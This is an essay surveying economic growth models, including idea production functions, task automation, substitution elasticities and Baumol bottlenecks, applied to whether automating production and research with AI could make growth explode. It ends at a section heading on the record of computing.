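# Creative-Destruction Growth Models and Transformative AI: Substitution, Bottlenecks and the Automation of Research

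## Growth models, automated tasks and the terms they use

Economic growth is the rise over time in what an economy produces, usually counted per person. *Growth and Ideas* (Jones 2004) puts average American income at about $1,800 in 1850 and $33,000 a century and a half later, or growth of roughly 2 per cent a year. A growth model is a small set of equations meant to explain what causes growth and what could speed it up or stop it. In one family, creative-destruction models, firms do research because a better product lets them take a market from the firm that holds it, and the economy grows as one takeover follows another. Other families leave firms out and track the stock of ideas, or the jobs that pass from people to machines.

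Economists have recently applied all of these models to artificial intelligence because AI might replace people in research as well as in production, while earlier machines did little to replace people in research. Much of the disagreement about what would happen if it did is over the values of φ and σ and how much firms can expect to earn.

### Productivity and ideas

An economy can produce more because it has more machines and workers, or because it gets more out of the ones it has. Economists write this as

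Y = A · F(K, L)

where Y is output, K is capital and L is labour. The multiplier A is total factor productivity, or TFP: output per combined unit of capital and labour. Nobody observes it directly. It is the part of growth left over once the extra inputs have had their due, so it picks up better technology along with anything else that raises output from the same machines and people.

*The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) breaks down American growth since the 1950s, which averaged 2 percentage points a year. It attributes 0.5 points to longer schooling, 0.2 to a rising share of the population in work, and none to more capital per unit of output. The remaining 1.3 points, most of the total, are total factor productivity (TFP), which Jones counts here as a multiplier on labour. He attributes 1.0 of them to new ideas and 0.3 to a better allocation of resources, chiefly the entry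 of women and Black Americans into jobs that discrimination had closed to them. He calls this a back-of-the-envelope exercise, and the 0.3 is especially uncertain.

These models treat ideas differently from other goods because many people can use the same idea at once. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, calls a good nonrival if one person's use of it does not limit another's. The code of a spreadsheet program is nonrival because it only has to be written once for any number of workers to use it, while computers are rival because a million workers need a million of them. Skills are also rival, because the ability to add is tied to a particular person, and training a second person costs as much as training the first.

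Romer illustrates the consequence with a firm that makes hard disks. Its engineers spend 10,000 hours designing a 20-megabyte drive, and a factory with 100 workers makes 100,000 drives a year, or 2 million megabytes of storage. (The paper prints "trillion", a units error.) To double output, the firm builds a second factory and hires another 100 workers, but it can reuse the design. If it had also doubled the design work to 20,000 hours and got a 30-megabyte drive, doubling every input would yield 6 million megabytes, three times the original output. Economists call this increasing returns to scale. It follows from nonrivalry alone, because doubling the rival inputs already doubles output and any improvement in the design adds to that.

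Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, but on the number of machines per person. Increasing returns also conflict with the textbook model of competition. Romer points out that if disk drives sell for the cost of making one more, the revenue just covers the factory and the wages, leaving nothing to pay for the engineers' 10,000 hours. To profit from research, a firm must be able to charge more than that, so a patent, a secret or a technical lock must keep rivals from using the idea for a while.

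### The idea production function

Researchers find the ideas, and the idea production function gives the pace at which they do it:

dA/dt = S^λ · A^φ

The left side is the number of new ideas per year, S is the number of researchers and A is the stock of existing ideas. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated work. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of new ideas per year when λ = 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.4 when λ = 0.5, because some researchers are working on the same ideas.

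The exponent φ represents returns to past ideas, meaning how the existing stock of ideas affects the discovery of new ones. Old discoveries may help, as when a new instrument makes the next experiment possible. They may also hinder, because people tend to find the easy things first. Jones compares this to fishing in a pond with 100 fish, where each catch makes the next one harder. The exponent is positive if the help outweighs the hindrance. The number of possible ideas is very large. Twenty steps in a chemical recipe can be ordered in about 2.4 × 10^18 ways, and someone who had tried one a second since the universe began would have tried less than a fifth of them. In response to a calculation of this sort, the economist George Akerlof reportedly questioned how many of the combinations would be useful.

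To get long-run growth out of the equation, divide both sides by A. The growth rate of ideas, g, is then

g = S^λ / A^(1−φ)

Suppose that g has settled at a constant value. The fraction on the right must then be constant as well, so its top and bottom have to grow at the same pace. If the number of researchers grows at rate n, the top grows at λn. The bottom grows at (1−φ)g. Setting the two equal gives

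g = λn / (1 − φ)

provided that φ is below 1. This is the central result of semi-endogenous growth theory, which goes back to Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. Research produces all of the growth, but its long-run rate depends on how fast the supply of researchers expands. A country can enlarge that supply for a time by moving people into laboratories. It cannot move more than everyone, so in the end n is population growth, unless something other than people can do research.

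How much hangs on φ is easiest to see with numbers. Take λ = 1 and an economy whose stock of ideas is growing at 2 per cent a year today. A century later the growth rate will be:

| Number of researchers | φ = 1 | φ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Stays fixed | 2% | 1% |
| Grows 1% a year | 5.4% | 2% |

At φ = 1 the stock of ideas drops out of the formula, so the growth rate is proportional to the number of researchers. Growth is steady if that number is fixed and accelerates if it rises. At φ = 0.5 a fixed team's growth rate halves over the century and keeps falling, and the team must grow steadily to keep growth at 2 per cent. If the research force doubles once, on top of its usual growth, the growth rate at φ = 1 stays twice as high as it would have been. At φ = 0.5 it doubles at first and then falls back to 2 per cent, though the economy ends up with four times the ideas it would otherwise have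 had.

Romer's model and the first creative-destruction models after it assumed φ = 1, which implies that growth accelerates as research effort expands (the accelerating cell in the table). But as Jones (1998) explains in *Growth: With or Without Scale Effects?*, research effort expanded through the twentieth century and growth rates did not rise with it. Later models, some by the founders of the creative-destruction school, kept φ = 1 within each product line but assumed that the number of product lines grows in step with population, which keeps the number of researchers per line constant. Jones replies that the two growth rates must match exactly. If product lines multiply more slowly than population, growth still accelerates, and if they multiply faster, long-run growth again depends on population. Most measured values of φ are below 1, though they vary widely between technologies.

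Growth can take a very long time to approach its long-run rate. Jones calculates how long an economy growing at 2 per cent a year would take to get halfway to a long-run rate of 1 per cent. It takes 14 years at φ = −2, 41 at φ = 0 and 203 at φ = 0.8. Because this transition can be so slow, he can hold that population growth is the only lasting source of growth and still attribute to it just 0.3 of America's 2 percentage points of annual growth. A rising share of people in research contributed about 0.7 points, but that share cannot rise for ever. Similarly, if AI caused a one-off jump in research effort, it could raise growth for decades even without changing the long-run rate.

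### Tasks, machines and weak links

The idea equation does not specify which work people do and which work machines do. For that, economists use a task model, in which output needs many tasks and labour does each one until capital can do it more cheaply. Zeira (1998), in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, developed the version most relevant here. Suppose that a machine that does the work of one packer costs $15 an hour to own and run. Firms will buy it where packers earn $25 an hour but not where they earn $10, so automation depends on wages as well as invention. Zeira found that labour-saving technology spreads only in countries whose productivity is already high, and then widens their lead.

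A simplified form of the model appears in Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. Output is the product of all the tasks, each raised to a power that reflects its importance, and this reduces to

Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

where α is the combined weight of the tasks that machines do. If A grows at rate g, output per worker grows in the long run at g/(1−α). The result exceeds g because part of any extra output goes into more machines, which produce more output in turn. With g at 1 per cent, a rise in α from one third to two thirds takes growth from 1.5 to 3 per cent.

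That prediction fits history badly. In this model α is also the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, so two centuries of automation should have raised both that share and the growth rate. But both were fairly stable in the United States for most of the twentieth century. One possible fix is to assume that the economy invents new tasks for people about as fast as it automates old ones. Aghion and colleagues explore another, starting from the fact that multiplying tasks together assumes something specific about how easily one task can substitute for another.

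The constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function turns that assumption into a dial. For two tasks of equal weight it reads

Y = (½·X₁^ρ + ½·X₂^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

where X₁ and X₂ are the amounts done of each task. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one makes up for less of the other. In exact terms, if the relative price of the two tasks changes by 1 per cent, buyers change the proportion in which they use them by σ per cent. At σ = 1 the function becomes the multiplicative one from before, here the square root of X₁ times X₂.

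Hold the second task at 1, because only people can do it and their number is fixed, and let machines expand the first without limit:

| σ | Output at X₁ = 1 | Output at X₁ = 100 | Output at X₁ = 1,000,000 | Ceiling on output | Share of spending on task 1 at X₁ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 | 1% |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 1,000 | none | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 30 | 250,500 | none | 91% |

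At σ = 0.5, a millionfold improvement in one task doubles output, and further improvement in that task can't raise output beyond that. The tasks are complements, and the one people do is a weak link, or bottleneck, which is an essential task that improves slowly and so limits total output. At σ = 2, output would still grow without limit if people stopped doing their task. The case σ = 1 is in between, since output has no ceiling but would fall to zero if nobody did the human task.

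A σ below 1 does not necessarily mean slow growth, because the ceiling on output can be far above its present level. In this example, the ceiling is 2 times present output at σ = 0.5, 16 times at σ = 0.8 and 512 times at σ = 0.9. In the last case the economy has a bottleneck in the strict sense, but the bottleneck might have little noticeable effect for a very long time. Growth also depends on the weights and on whether the weak link stays fixed or merely improves more slowly than the rest.

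The last column of the table illustrates an observation that the economist William Baumol made in 1967. Sectors whose productivity rises fast tend to shrink as a share of the economy, and sectors that hardly improve take up more of it. At σ = 0.5, a hundredfold expansion of the first task cuts its price relative to the second by a factor of ten thousand, so buyers get far more of it but spend far less on it. Agriculture's share has shrunk in this way, and manufacturing's is shrinking in many countries, while many services, which improve slowly, have gained share. Baumol called this process "cost disease". Aghion and colleagues take it as a warning that, even with AI, growth may be limited by whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve", however much everything else improves. They use the same function in the idea equation, with research tasks in place of production tasks, so there are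 two values of σ to debate, one for making goods and one for making discoveries.

### Firms and transformative AI

The equations so far include no firm that could lose its business. In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), Joseph Schumpeter used the term creative destruction for the process in which new products and methods drive out old ones and the companies that depend on them. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt turned it into a mathematical model in 1992, and in 2025 they shared the Nobel prize in economics with Joel Mokyr. In Romer's model, a new idea adds a product without displacing existing ones. *Sustained growth through creative destruction* (Klenow, 2025) explains that in Aghion and Howitt's model, a new idea takes the market from the incumbent, the firm that currently holds it. Klenow's example is a drug that is 10 per cent better than the one on sale. Patients gain the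 10 per cent, but the new firm may collect all of the old firm's profit. Economists call that transfer business stealing, and it can tempt firms into more research than society would want. Each idea also helps later inventors, but the first inventor earns nothing for that help, which can lead firms to do too little research. The new firm may also lose the market to a later one, and the sooner it expects to, the less a discovery is worth to it.

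Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, define transformative AI by its economic effect, as AI that makes capital a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth on its own. On the evidence they cite, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) is at or below 1 today, so adding machines without improving technology runs into a shortage of people to work with them. If machines could do everything workers can, they could also build more machines. Output would then grow exponentially even if the machines never improved, and labour's share of income would fall towards zero. Artificial general intelligence is usually defined instead by its ability to match skilled people at every cognitive task. A system could meet that standard without being transformative if robotics lagged behind and physical work remained a bottleneck.

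Four views of what AI will do to growth have come out of these tools. On the explosive-growth view, machines that replace people in production and research turn their output into more machines and ideas, so the growth rate keeps rising, in the extreme case towards infinite output at a finite date. On the bottleneck view, σ is below 1, and the essential tasks that resist automation hold back total output however good machines become at the others. On the modest-gains view, AI will cut costs on too few tasks this decade, and by too little on each, to add much to TFP. On the fourth view, growth depends on what innovators can earn before a rival displaces them. This view also allows for AI to slow or even end growth, which the others mostly do not. Aghion and colleagues note that this could happen if some steps of research still need people and AI makes business stealing so much worse that people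 stop investing in research.

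## The case that automating production and research makes growth explode

Growth has accelerated before. The world had about 200 million people at the start of the first century and took 1,100 years to double that number. The next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years, according to rounded figures in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Semi-endogenous growth theory explains the acceleration as a feedback loop in which extra output fed more people, some of whom had ideas that raised output again. The loop weakened around 1900, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children. Output still pays for research, but extra output no longer leads to more births and therefore more researchers.

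On the explosive-growth view, AI would restore the loop, because an economy can spend its output on machines that do people's work. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, argue that this sets AI apart from electricity, cars and ordinary computers, because labour is the most important input and the only major one that an economy can't expand by reinvesting its output. They concede that data on the distant past are poor and that economists dispute how well models of accelerating growth fit them.

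They define "explosive growth" as world output exceeding its previous record by more than 30 per cent in a year, roughly ten times the usual pace. This is a much weaker condition than infinite output, since an economy could meet it for a decade and then slow down.

### Four routes to a singularity

Aghion and colleagues describe four ways in which AI could make the growth rate rise without limit. Output stays finite at every date in one of them, but in the other three it can become infinite at a finite date, which is a mathematical singularity. No real economy can produce infinite output, so this result means that growth would keep speeding up until it met some limit that the equations leave out.

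The finite case arises when machines take over every task in the production of goods. Labour then drops out of the production function, leaving

Y = A · K

If the economy saves a share s of its output and a fraction δ of its machines wears out each year, capital grows at sA − δ. Output grows at

g_Y = g + sA − δ

where g is the growth rate of A. Suppose that a machine yields half its own value in output each year, that people save 20 per cent, that 5 per cent of machines wear out and that technology improves by 2 per cent a year. Output then grows by 7 per cent a year at first, 17 per cent after 35 years, 37 per cent after 70 and 77 per cent after 105. In today's economy steady progress in A produces steady growth. Here each improvement lets machines multiply faster, so steady progress produces accelerating growth.

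Automating research has a stronger effect. Suppose that people still make all the goods but machines do all the research, so that

dA/dt = K · A^φ

To see what happens, let capital simply keep pace with ideas and put A in place of K. The equation becomes dA/dt = A^(1+φ), and the growth rate of ideas is A^φ. If φ is above 0, every new idea raises the growth rate. Solving the equation gives the time until output becomes infinite:

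t* = 1 / (φ · g₀)

where g₀ is the growth rate at the start. For an economy that starts at 2 per cent a year, this works out as follows:

| φ | Years until the singularity | Growth rate after 25 years | Growth rate after 45 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 2% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 500 | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 2.7% | 3.6% |
| 1 | 50 | 4% | 20% |

The sign of φ determines whether a singularity happens, but a value just above 0 would make no visible difference for generations. For any φ that produces a singularity, the growth rate takes half of the time before the singularity to double, and most of the acceleration comes near the end. A long initial period without visible acceleration is therefore weak evidence against an explosion.

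Capital grows more slowly than ideas, but Aghion and colleagues show that the result still holds when the model treats the two separately. If they grew at the same rate, the term A^φ would make the growth of ideas accelerate, so ideas must come to grow faster than capital. This leaves more output to reinvest per machine, so capital growth speeds up too. With the constants set to 1, the product of the two growth rates is A^φ, because the ratio of capital to ideas cancels. The larger of two numbers is at least the square root of their product, and ideas have the larger growth rate, so they grow at a rate of at least A^(φ/2), which is enough for a singularity.

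The algebra rests on Romer's increasing returns, which mean that if ideas double along with workers and machines, output more than doubles. Increasing returns have not made growth explode in modern times because population does not grow with output. Once machines do the research, the economy can use its output to expand the inputs to research.

Full automation isn't strictly necessary. Aghion and colleagues also consider the multiplicative case, σ = 1, which economists call Cobb-Douglas:

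Y = A^η · K^a · L^(1−a)

dA/dt = K^b · S^λ · A^φ

The exponent a is the weight of the goods tasks that machines do, b is the weight of the research tasks that machines do, and η measures how strongly ideas raise output. The numbers of workers and researchers, L and S, stay fixed. Growth explodes if

η·b / [(1 − a)(1 − φ)] > 1

Trammell and Korinek give a quick way to see where this comes from. Suppose that the capital stock stays proportional to output. Then the first equation makes K proportional to A^(η/(1−a)). Putting that into the second equation shows that the growth rate of ideas is proportional to

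A^(ηb/(1−a) − (1−φ))

The first part of the exponent measures how much ideas help later research by raising output, which pays for more machines. The second part measures the drag from diminishing returns. If the first part is larger, growth speeds up as A rises. With a, b and φ all equal to one half and η = 1, the left side of the condition is 2, so automating half of each kind of work would be enough for growth to explode. This holds only at σ = 1. If σ is below 1, machines must take over every task before growth can explode in these models.

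The condition still holds, but Charles Jones has posted a corrected copy of the chapter in which he marks the last step of the published proof as wrong. He credits Philip Trammell with a correct proof and links to another by the AI model ChatGPT 5.2 Pro.

Aghion and colleagues do not check the condition against measured returns to research, but the check is simple. If η = 1, φ = −2 and machines do all research (b = 1), the condition becomes 1/[3(1 − a)] > 1, so a must exceed 2/3. Capital's share of income is about one third today, which makes the left side 0.5. Growth would therefore not explode even with machines doing all the research. If machines did half of the research, a would have to exceed 5/6.

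The choice of φ = −2 has some empirical support. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that λ/(1−φ) is about one third for the American economy, which implies a φ of about −2 if λ = 1.

The remaining route is the one that futurists usually have in mind, an AI that improves itself. Let C be its ability at cognitive tasks, and let

dC/dt = C^(1+ω)

This is the same equation as before with intelligence in place of ideas, so C becomes infinite at a finite date if ω is above 0. Output doesn't necessarily become infinite too, because if production also needs physical work, greater machine intelligence alone may add rather little. For output to explode, the AI would have to do research that makes physical tasks more productive at a rate that rises with C.

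Aghion and colleagues doubt that this would always work. Carnot's theorem, for example, limits the efficiency of power plants, however well designed. They also point out that AI may fix some causes of diminishing returns but not others. Human researchers spend longer and longer learning what others already know, and a machine that can absorb far more of that knowledge may escape this burden. But if the easy discoveries have already been made, the machine will be left with the harder ones, just as human researchers are.

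### Automating research without automating production

The Cobb-Douglas arithmetic is consistent with a broader finding in Trammell and Korinek's literature review. They find that automating production alone is enough to raise growth dramatically under almost any standard assumptions, but that automating research alone may not be.

Their argument about production holds even if the machines are expensive at first. As long as someone could build a machine able to do all human work at some price, rising wages would eventually make it worth buying. This takes Zeira's point about wages and automation to its limit. A fall in saving probably wouldn't prevent the acceleration either. People might save a smaller share of their income as they get richer, but under the usual assumptions about how they trade present against future consumption, that share cannot fall fast enough.

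Natural resources are a more serious constraint, because an economy cannot manufacture land. Trammell and Korinek note that resources earn less than 5 per cent of income and that the share is not clearly rising. If the share is 5 per cent and machines can replace all labour, the weight of capital rises from about 33 to 95 per cent. If technology kept improving by 1 per cent a year, long-run growth would then rise from 1.5 to 20 per cent a year. This growth would be steady, so it isn't a singularity, but it would be far faster than any rich country has experienced.

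To model an economy that automates research but keeps people in production, Trammell and Korinek assume that capital and labour remain complements in making goods, so output is roughly proportional to A times the number of workers. Capital can then sustain growth without a growing population only if λ/(1−φ) is at least 1, and it makes growth explosive only if the ratio is above 1. The measured value is one third, well below that threshold. Automated research still raises the long-run growth rate from a third of population growth to half of it, or from 0.33 to 0.5 per cent a year if the population grows by 1 per cent a year.

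In the short run, though, total research effort could rise very quickly. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software matched the efficiency of the human brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The stock of chips had been doubling every ten months, and research effort could grow with it, at least until the supply of computing power became a limit. This surge would fade if research stayed the only automated activity. But it might produce better robots, which would automate production and could thereby bring about a permanent change in growth.

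Machines may also get better returns from research than people do. A laboratory that doubles its computing power can build a single larger system, which may raise λ, whereas one that doubles its staff gets more separate brains that can communicate only slowly. It can also run many copies of its best AI researcher, while expanding a human profession means hiring less able people. One estimate that corrects for the falling ability of human recruits puts λ/(1−φ) at about three fifths. With research fully automated, the weight of capital in production would then need to exceed only 40 per cent for growth to explode, which is not far above its present level.

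Returns also vary between industries. Trammell and Korinek calculate a ratio of about 5 for semiconductors, assuming that chip research gained nothing from progress elsewhere, and they cite estimates above 1 for AI software.

However, some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, so there may be a maximum growth rate that no number of researchers can exceed. Research may also depend on what people learn by making and using things, in which case even ten million AI researchers as capable as Einstein would soon have to wait for the rest of the economy to supply new information. Trammell and Korinek consider the question open.

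Erdil and Besiroglu use the same estimate of returns to research but are more optimistic. They calculate that growth becomes explosive if the inputs that an economy can accumulate have a combined weight above 0.68 in production, which is the two-thirds threshold with a slightly more exact figure for the returns. They consider this threshold low because they have in mind AI that can replace workers throughout the economy. Nearly every input could then be accumulated, and a would be close to 0.95 instead of one third. At that value, with φ = −2 and η = 1, machines would need to do only about 15 per cent of research for growth to explode. The two papers therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. For an economy with average returns to research, the explosive case depends mostly on automating the production of goods and services.

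### Feedback between technologies

These calculations treat technology as a single quantity with a single φ, which could be misleading if AI enters first in the industries where research pays best. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) instead models an innovation network of several research sectors, where progress or automation in one sector makes research in the others more productive. For instance, better AI software supplies more and better virtual researchers for work on chips, and better chips run more of that software. Korinek, who co-wrote the paper, and Trammell describe an earlier version as a generalisation of the Cobb-Douglas condition.

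The model has two feedback loops. In the technological loop, an advance in one sector directly helps research in another. In the economic loop, an advance raises output, and the extra output funds more research. Davidson and colleagues find that growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas.

With a single technology, a much simpler case than theirs, this amounts to adding one term to the earlier condition:

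τ + η·b/(1 − a) > 1 − φ

Here τ is the percentage by which a 1 per cent advance in technology raises effective research effort with research spending held fixed. The next term is the economic loop, and the right side is the drag from diminishing returns. At φ = −2 the drag is 3. With η = 1, fully automated research and capital's present weight of one third, the economic loop contributes 1.5, so τ would have to exceed the remaining 1.5.

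Growth can explode in a network of sectors even if it could not in any one of them alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each advance in AI software generates 80 per cent of the extra research effort that the next advance needs, and that the figure for chips is 50 per cent. On its own, progress in either sector would gradually slow down, and chip progress would slow sooner. Suppose also that an advance in chips supplies 40 per cent of what software research needs, and an equal advance in software supplies 30 per cent of what chip research needs. Growth explodes if the product of these two cross-effects exceeds the product of the sectors' own shortfalls, which are 20 and 50 per cent. Here it does, because 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. If both cross-effects were 30 per cent, their product would be 0.09 and progress would fade.

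Davidson and colleagues then run a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. In the simulation, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation in other sectors lead to a singularity within six years.

Much of the contrast with the two-thirds threshold comes from giving a central role to AI's own technologies. Past research on chips and AI software seems to have met much weaker diminishing returns than research in general. If those returns hold up, these two fast-moving sectors can raise growth in the slower ones, but if they fall as AI advances, a calibration to past trends will overstate the speed. The six years also start only once machines do all software research, so the figure is not a forecast of when that will happen.

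Davidson and colleagues argue that bottlenecks do not overturn the result if tasks are automated fast enough. In the task model, when σ is below 1, the research tasks that still need people hold back the rest. Each newly automated task lets the same number of researchers concentrate on fewer remaining tasks, so rapid automation can loosen the human bottleneck faster than growing research effort tightens it. Proponents of the bottleneck view mainly dispute that automation would be this fast.

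Forethought puts rough probabilities on three loops of this kind. Its measure, r, is the number of times a technology's performance doubles each time the total research effort put into it doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because each doubling of performance then takes less time than the one before. When several loops operate together, Forethought adds their r values.

| Loop | What AI does | Chance that this loop alone gives accelerating progress | Chance with the loops above it added |
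|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improves algorithms, training methods and data | about 50% | n/a |
| Chip technology | Designs better chips and chip-making equipment | about 65% | about 75% |
| Chip production | Builds chips and factories, using robots | about 80% | about 90% |

The chip-technology estimate depends heavily on judgement. The note starts from a historical r of about 5, then lowers it to 3 because human thinking accounts for perhaps 60 per cent of what goes into chip research. It doubles that to 6 because better chips also allow more capable AI, then cuts it to 4 because the easiest improvements come first. Finally, it lowers r by an unspecified amount because some experts believe that present chip designs are nearing physical limits. The argument for chip production is simpler. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, which gives an r of 1, and any improvement in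 the robots raises it.

Forethought calls this a rough research note. Its estimates exclude regulation and other human obstacles, so the overall chances of acceleration are lower than those in the table. The loops also share some risks, and all three would weaken if extra intelligence turned out to be of little use in research. The note relies on mathematical work by Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden, who also co-wrote the innovation-network paper, so the note and the paper should not count as independent support for the same conclusion.

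### Explosive growth without new ideas

The arguments so far all depend on returns to research, which economists measure poorly. Erdil and Besiroglu add two arguments that would hold even if technology did not improve.

One is that the number of AI workers could grow very quickly. They take an ordinary production function with constant technology and let the economy invest in both machines and AI workers. With American values for capital and labour, output grows by more than 30 per cent a year if an AI worker costs no more than

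$150,000 · s^(10/7)

where s is again the share of output saved. They estimate the cost from the human brain, which on one central estimate performs about 10^15 operations a second. At the hardware prices they use, matching that takes about $15,000 of chips and electricity. The formula then requires a saving rate of about 20 per cent, which is normal for a rich country.

The result depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's computing power. If the brain performs 10^16 operations a second, the cost is $150,000, and the economy would have to save its entire output. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that explosive growth looks unlikely in that case at current prices, but they expect prices, which have recently halved about every two and a half years, to fall. Their calculation also omits the cost of robot bodies and treats wear and tear as negligible. If 30 per cent of the machines and AI systems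 wore out each year, the required saving rate would double to 40 per cent, which only a few East Asian economies have reached.

Their other argument concerns a single large jump in output. Suppose AI makes 90 per cent of tasks practically free and σ is 0.5. The last 10 per cent still limits output, but at a much higher level. The free tasks raise output tenfold, and moving all workers and equipment to the other tasks raises it tenfold again. If this hundredfold increase took ten years, growth would average 58 per cent a year. Over twenty years it would average 26 per cent, below the 30 per cent mark.

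The argument depends heavily on its inputs. In a less favourable case, where a quarter of tasks still need people and σ is one third, output rises only eightfold, and that rise would have to take less than eight years to count as explosive. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this their weakest argument, partly because nobody knows what fraction of tasks would resist automation and partly because no real machine is infinitely productive.

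### Objections and replies

Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine objections and judge how likely each is to prevent explosive growth if AI can replace people in most work. They rate all nine "unlikely" or lower, though some of their replies are stronger than others.

Governments might restrict AI by limiting the training of large models, requiring human supervision in courts and hospitals, or using copyright law to withhold training data. Those who expect explosive growth reply that the potential gains are enormous and that better software and chips keep making AI cheaper to train, so restrictions would become steadily harder to enforce. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a precedent from the Industrial Revolution, when England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers defeated the bans, and the government had abandoned them by the 1840s.

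The precedent applies to only part of the objection. England was trying to keep its inventions from other countries, not from its own factories. A rule that hospitals must employ human doctors applies at home and is much easier to enforce.

Shortages of land, energy or equipment might also limit growth. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that energy use could rise about a thousandfold before it matched the sunlight that reaches Earth, and that built-up land could expand nearly a hundredfold. That leaves room for a short explosion. At 30 per cent a year, a hundredfold expansion takes less than eighteen years, and growth could last longer only if output per hectare rose. For equipment, the best precedent is China, which sustained growth of about 10 per cent a year and briefly reached 15, half the explosive threshold. Erdil and Besiroglu consider 30 per cent plausible with AI helping to build the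 factories, but no economy has grown that fast.

Another objection is that automation could be slow, because some tasks may need far more computing power or data than others. General-purpose robots seem the most likely to face a long delay. If output rose ten-thousandfold over 80 years, growth would average only 12 per cent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu think that 30 to 40 years is the longest plausible delay between AI's first noticeable effect on the economy and full automation. Even over 40 years, the same rise would average 26 per cent a year, slightly below their threshold for explosive growth.

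Automation can still make growth explode when tasks are complements. The tasks not yet automated hold back all the others, so most of the gain comes when the last ones are automated. This argument holds only if every essential task is eventually automated.

Firms might be unable to trust AI systems with important work. AI alignment is the problem of getting such systems to reliably do what people intend. Erdil and Besiroglu give the example of language models that cite nonexistent papers. If people have to check every result or make every major decision, their time becomes the bottleneck, which has the same effect in the model as leaving some tasks unautomated. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that explosive growth could fail if a quarter of tasks stayed with people and σ were about one third, but they regard both values as pessimistic.

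They answer the other five objections more briefly:

| Objection | Reply | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Official statistics would fail to show the growth | Past revisions of GDP show no consistent bias, and counting free online content would have added only about 0.03 points a year to American growth from 1995 to 2014 | unlikely |
| Research may be harder than current estimates suggest | A fast-growing stock of AI workers could produce explosive growth without new ideas | very unlikely |
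| People may prefer goods and services from other people, as they prefer to watch human chess players | This probably affects 5 to 10 per cent of tasks, and output could still rise a thousandfold or more | very unlikely |
| Computers, electricity and cars did not speed up growth | None of them could replace labour in general | very unlikely |
| The laws of physics limit production | Present output is thousands of times below the relevant limits | very unlikely |

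The reply about research relies on the estimated cost of an AI worker. If AI workers stayed expensive, explosive growth would again depend on research, and the objection would regain much of its force.

Erdil and Besiroglu think that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI becomes able to do most or all human work. They consider any probability below 20 per cent unreasonably low. They also warn against high confidence either way, because predicting explosive growth means applying growth models far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

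Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the nine obstacles are not independent, so adding up their probabilities, even if each is small, would exaggerate the total and the case for a lower figure. For example, the objections about unreliable AI and the preference for human work both require a low σ, so they fail together if σ is high but could both hold if it is low.

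## The case that hard-to-automate tasks keep growth slow

When σ is below 1, growth can explode only after machines have taken over every essential task. On the bottleneck view, the last of those tasks will take a long time to automate, and growth will stay fairly close to its present pace until then. The case rests on a model of an economy that automates nearly everything and still grows steadily, and on an attempt to measure automation's effects since 1950.

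### Steady growth with almost everything automated

Aghion and colleagues wanted a model in which automation could continue for generations without raising either the growth rate or capital's share of income. Let β be the fraction of tasks that machines do. If the economy spreads its capital K evenly over those tasks and its workers L evenly over the others, each automated task gets K/β of capital and each remaining task gets L/(1−β) workers. With σ at 0.5 and other technology held constant, the CES function becomes

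1/Y = β²/K + (1−β)²/L

With labor L = 1 and capital K = 100, output is 3.96 when machines do half of the tasks. Unlimited capital would raise it only to 4, because the half done by workers limits total output. If machines do three quarters of the tasks, output rises to 14.7 with the same capital and labor.

Automation therefore acts like an improvement in labour. The workers now concentrate on half as many tasks, so each of those tasks gets twice as many people. In general, automation multiplies the effectiveness of labour by

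(1/(1−β))^(1/(1−σ))

At σ = 0.5, this factor for labor rises from 4 to 16 as β rises from one half to three quarters. The matching factor for capital, with β in place of 1−β, falls from 4 to 1.8 because the same machines are spread over more tasks. Aghion and colleagues call this surprising, since one might expect automation to make capital more effective. The result reverses if σ is above 1.

If firms automate 1 per cent of the remaining tasks every year and σ = 0.5, labour becomes about 2 per cent more effective each year. Once capital has caught up, output also grows by 2 per cent a year, with no other technical progress. In an economy that started with no automation, people would do 37 per cent of tasks after a century and 5 per cent after three centuries, but long-run growth would still be 2 per cent a year.

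Two opposing forces determine capital's share of income. Automating a task moves income from workers to the owners of machines, while Baumol's cost disease shrinks the share of spending that goes to whatever machines make cheap. In the example that Aghion and colleagues plot, capital's share starts at zero and levels off at around one third. Workers still earn about two thirds of all income, even as the fraction of tasks they do shrinks toward zero, because those tasks are essential and expensive.

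The one-third capital share comes from the numbers Aghion and colleagues chose. At σ = 0.5, the share settles at annual output divided by the capital stock (in the model's units), so it is one third if capital is worth three years of output and one half if it is worth two. The steady growth also comes from assuming that firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks. Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that under a different account of how research leads to automation, either automation or the drag from hard-to-automate tasks could dominate, and that economists don't know enough to choose between these accounts.

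### The record of computing

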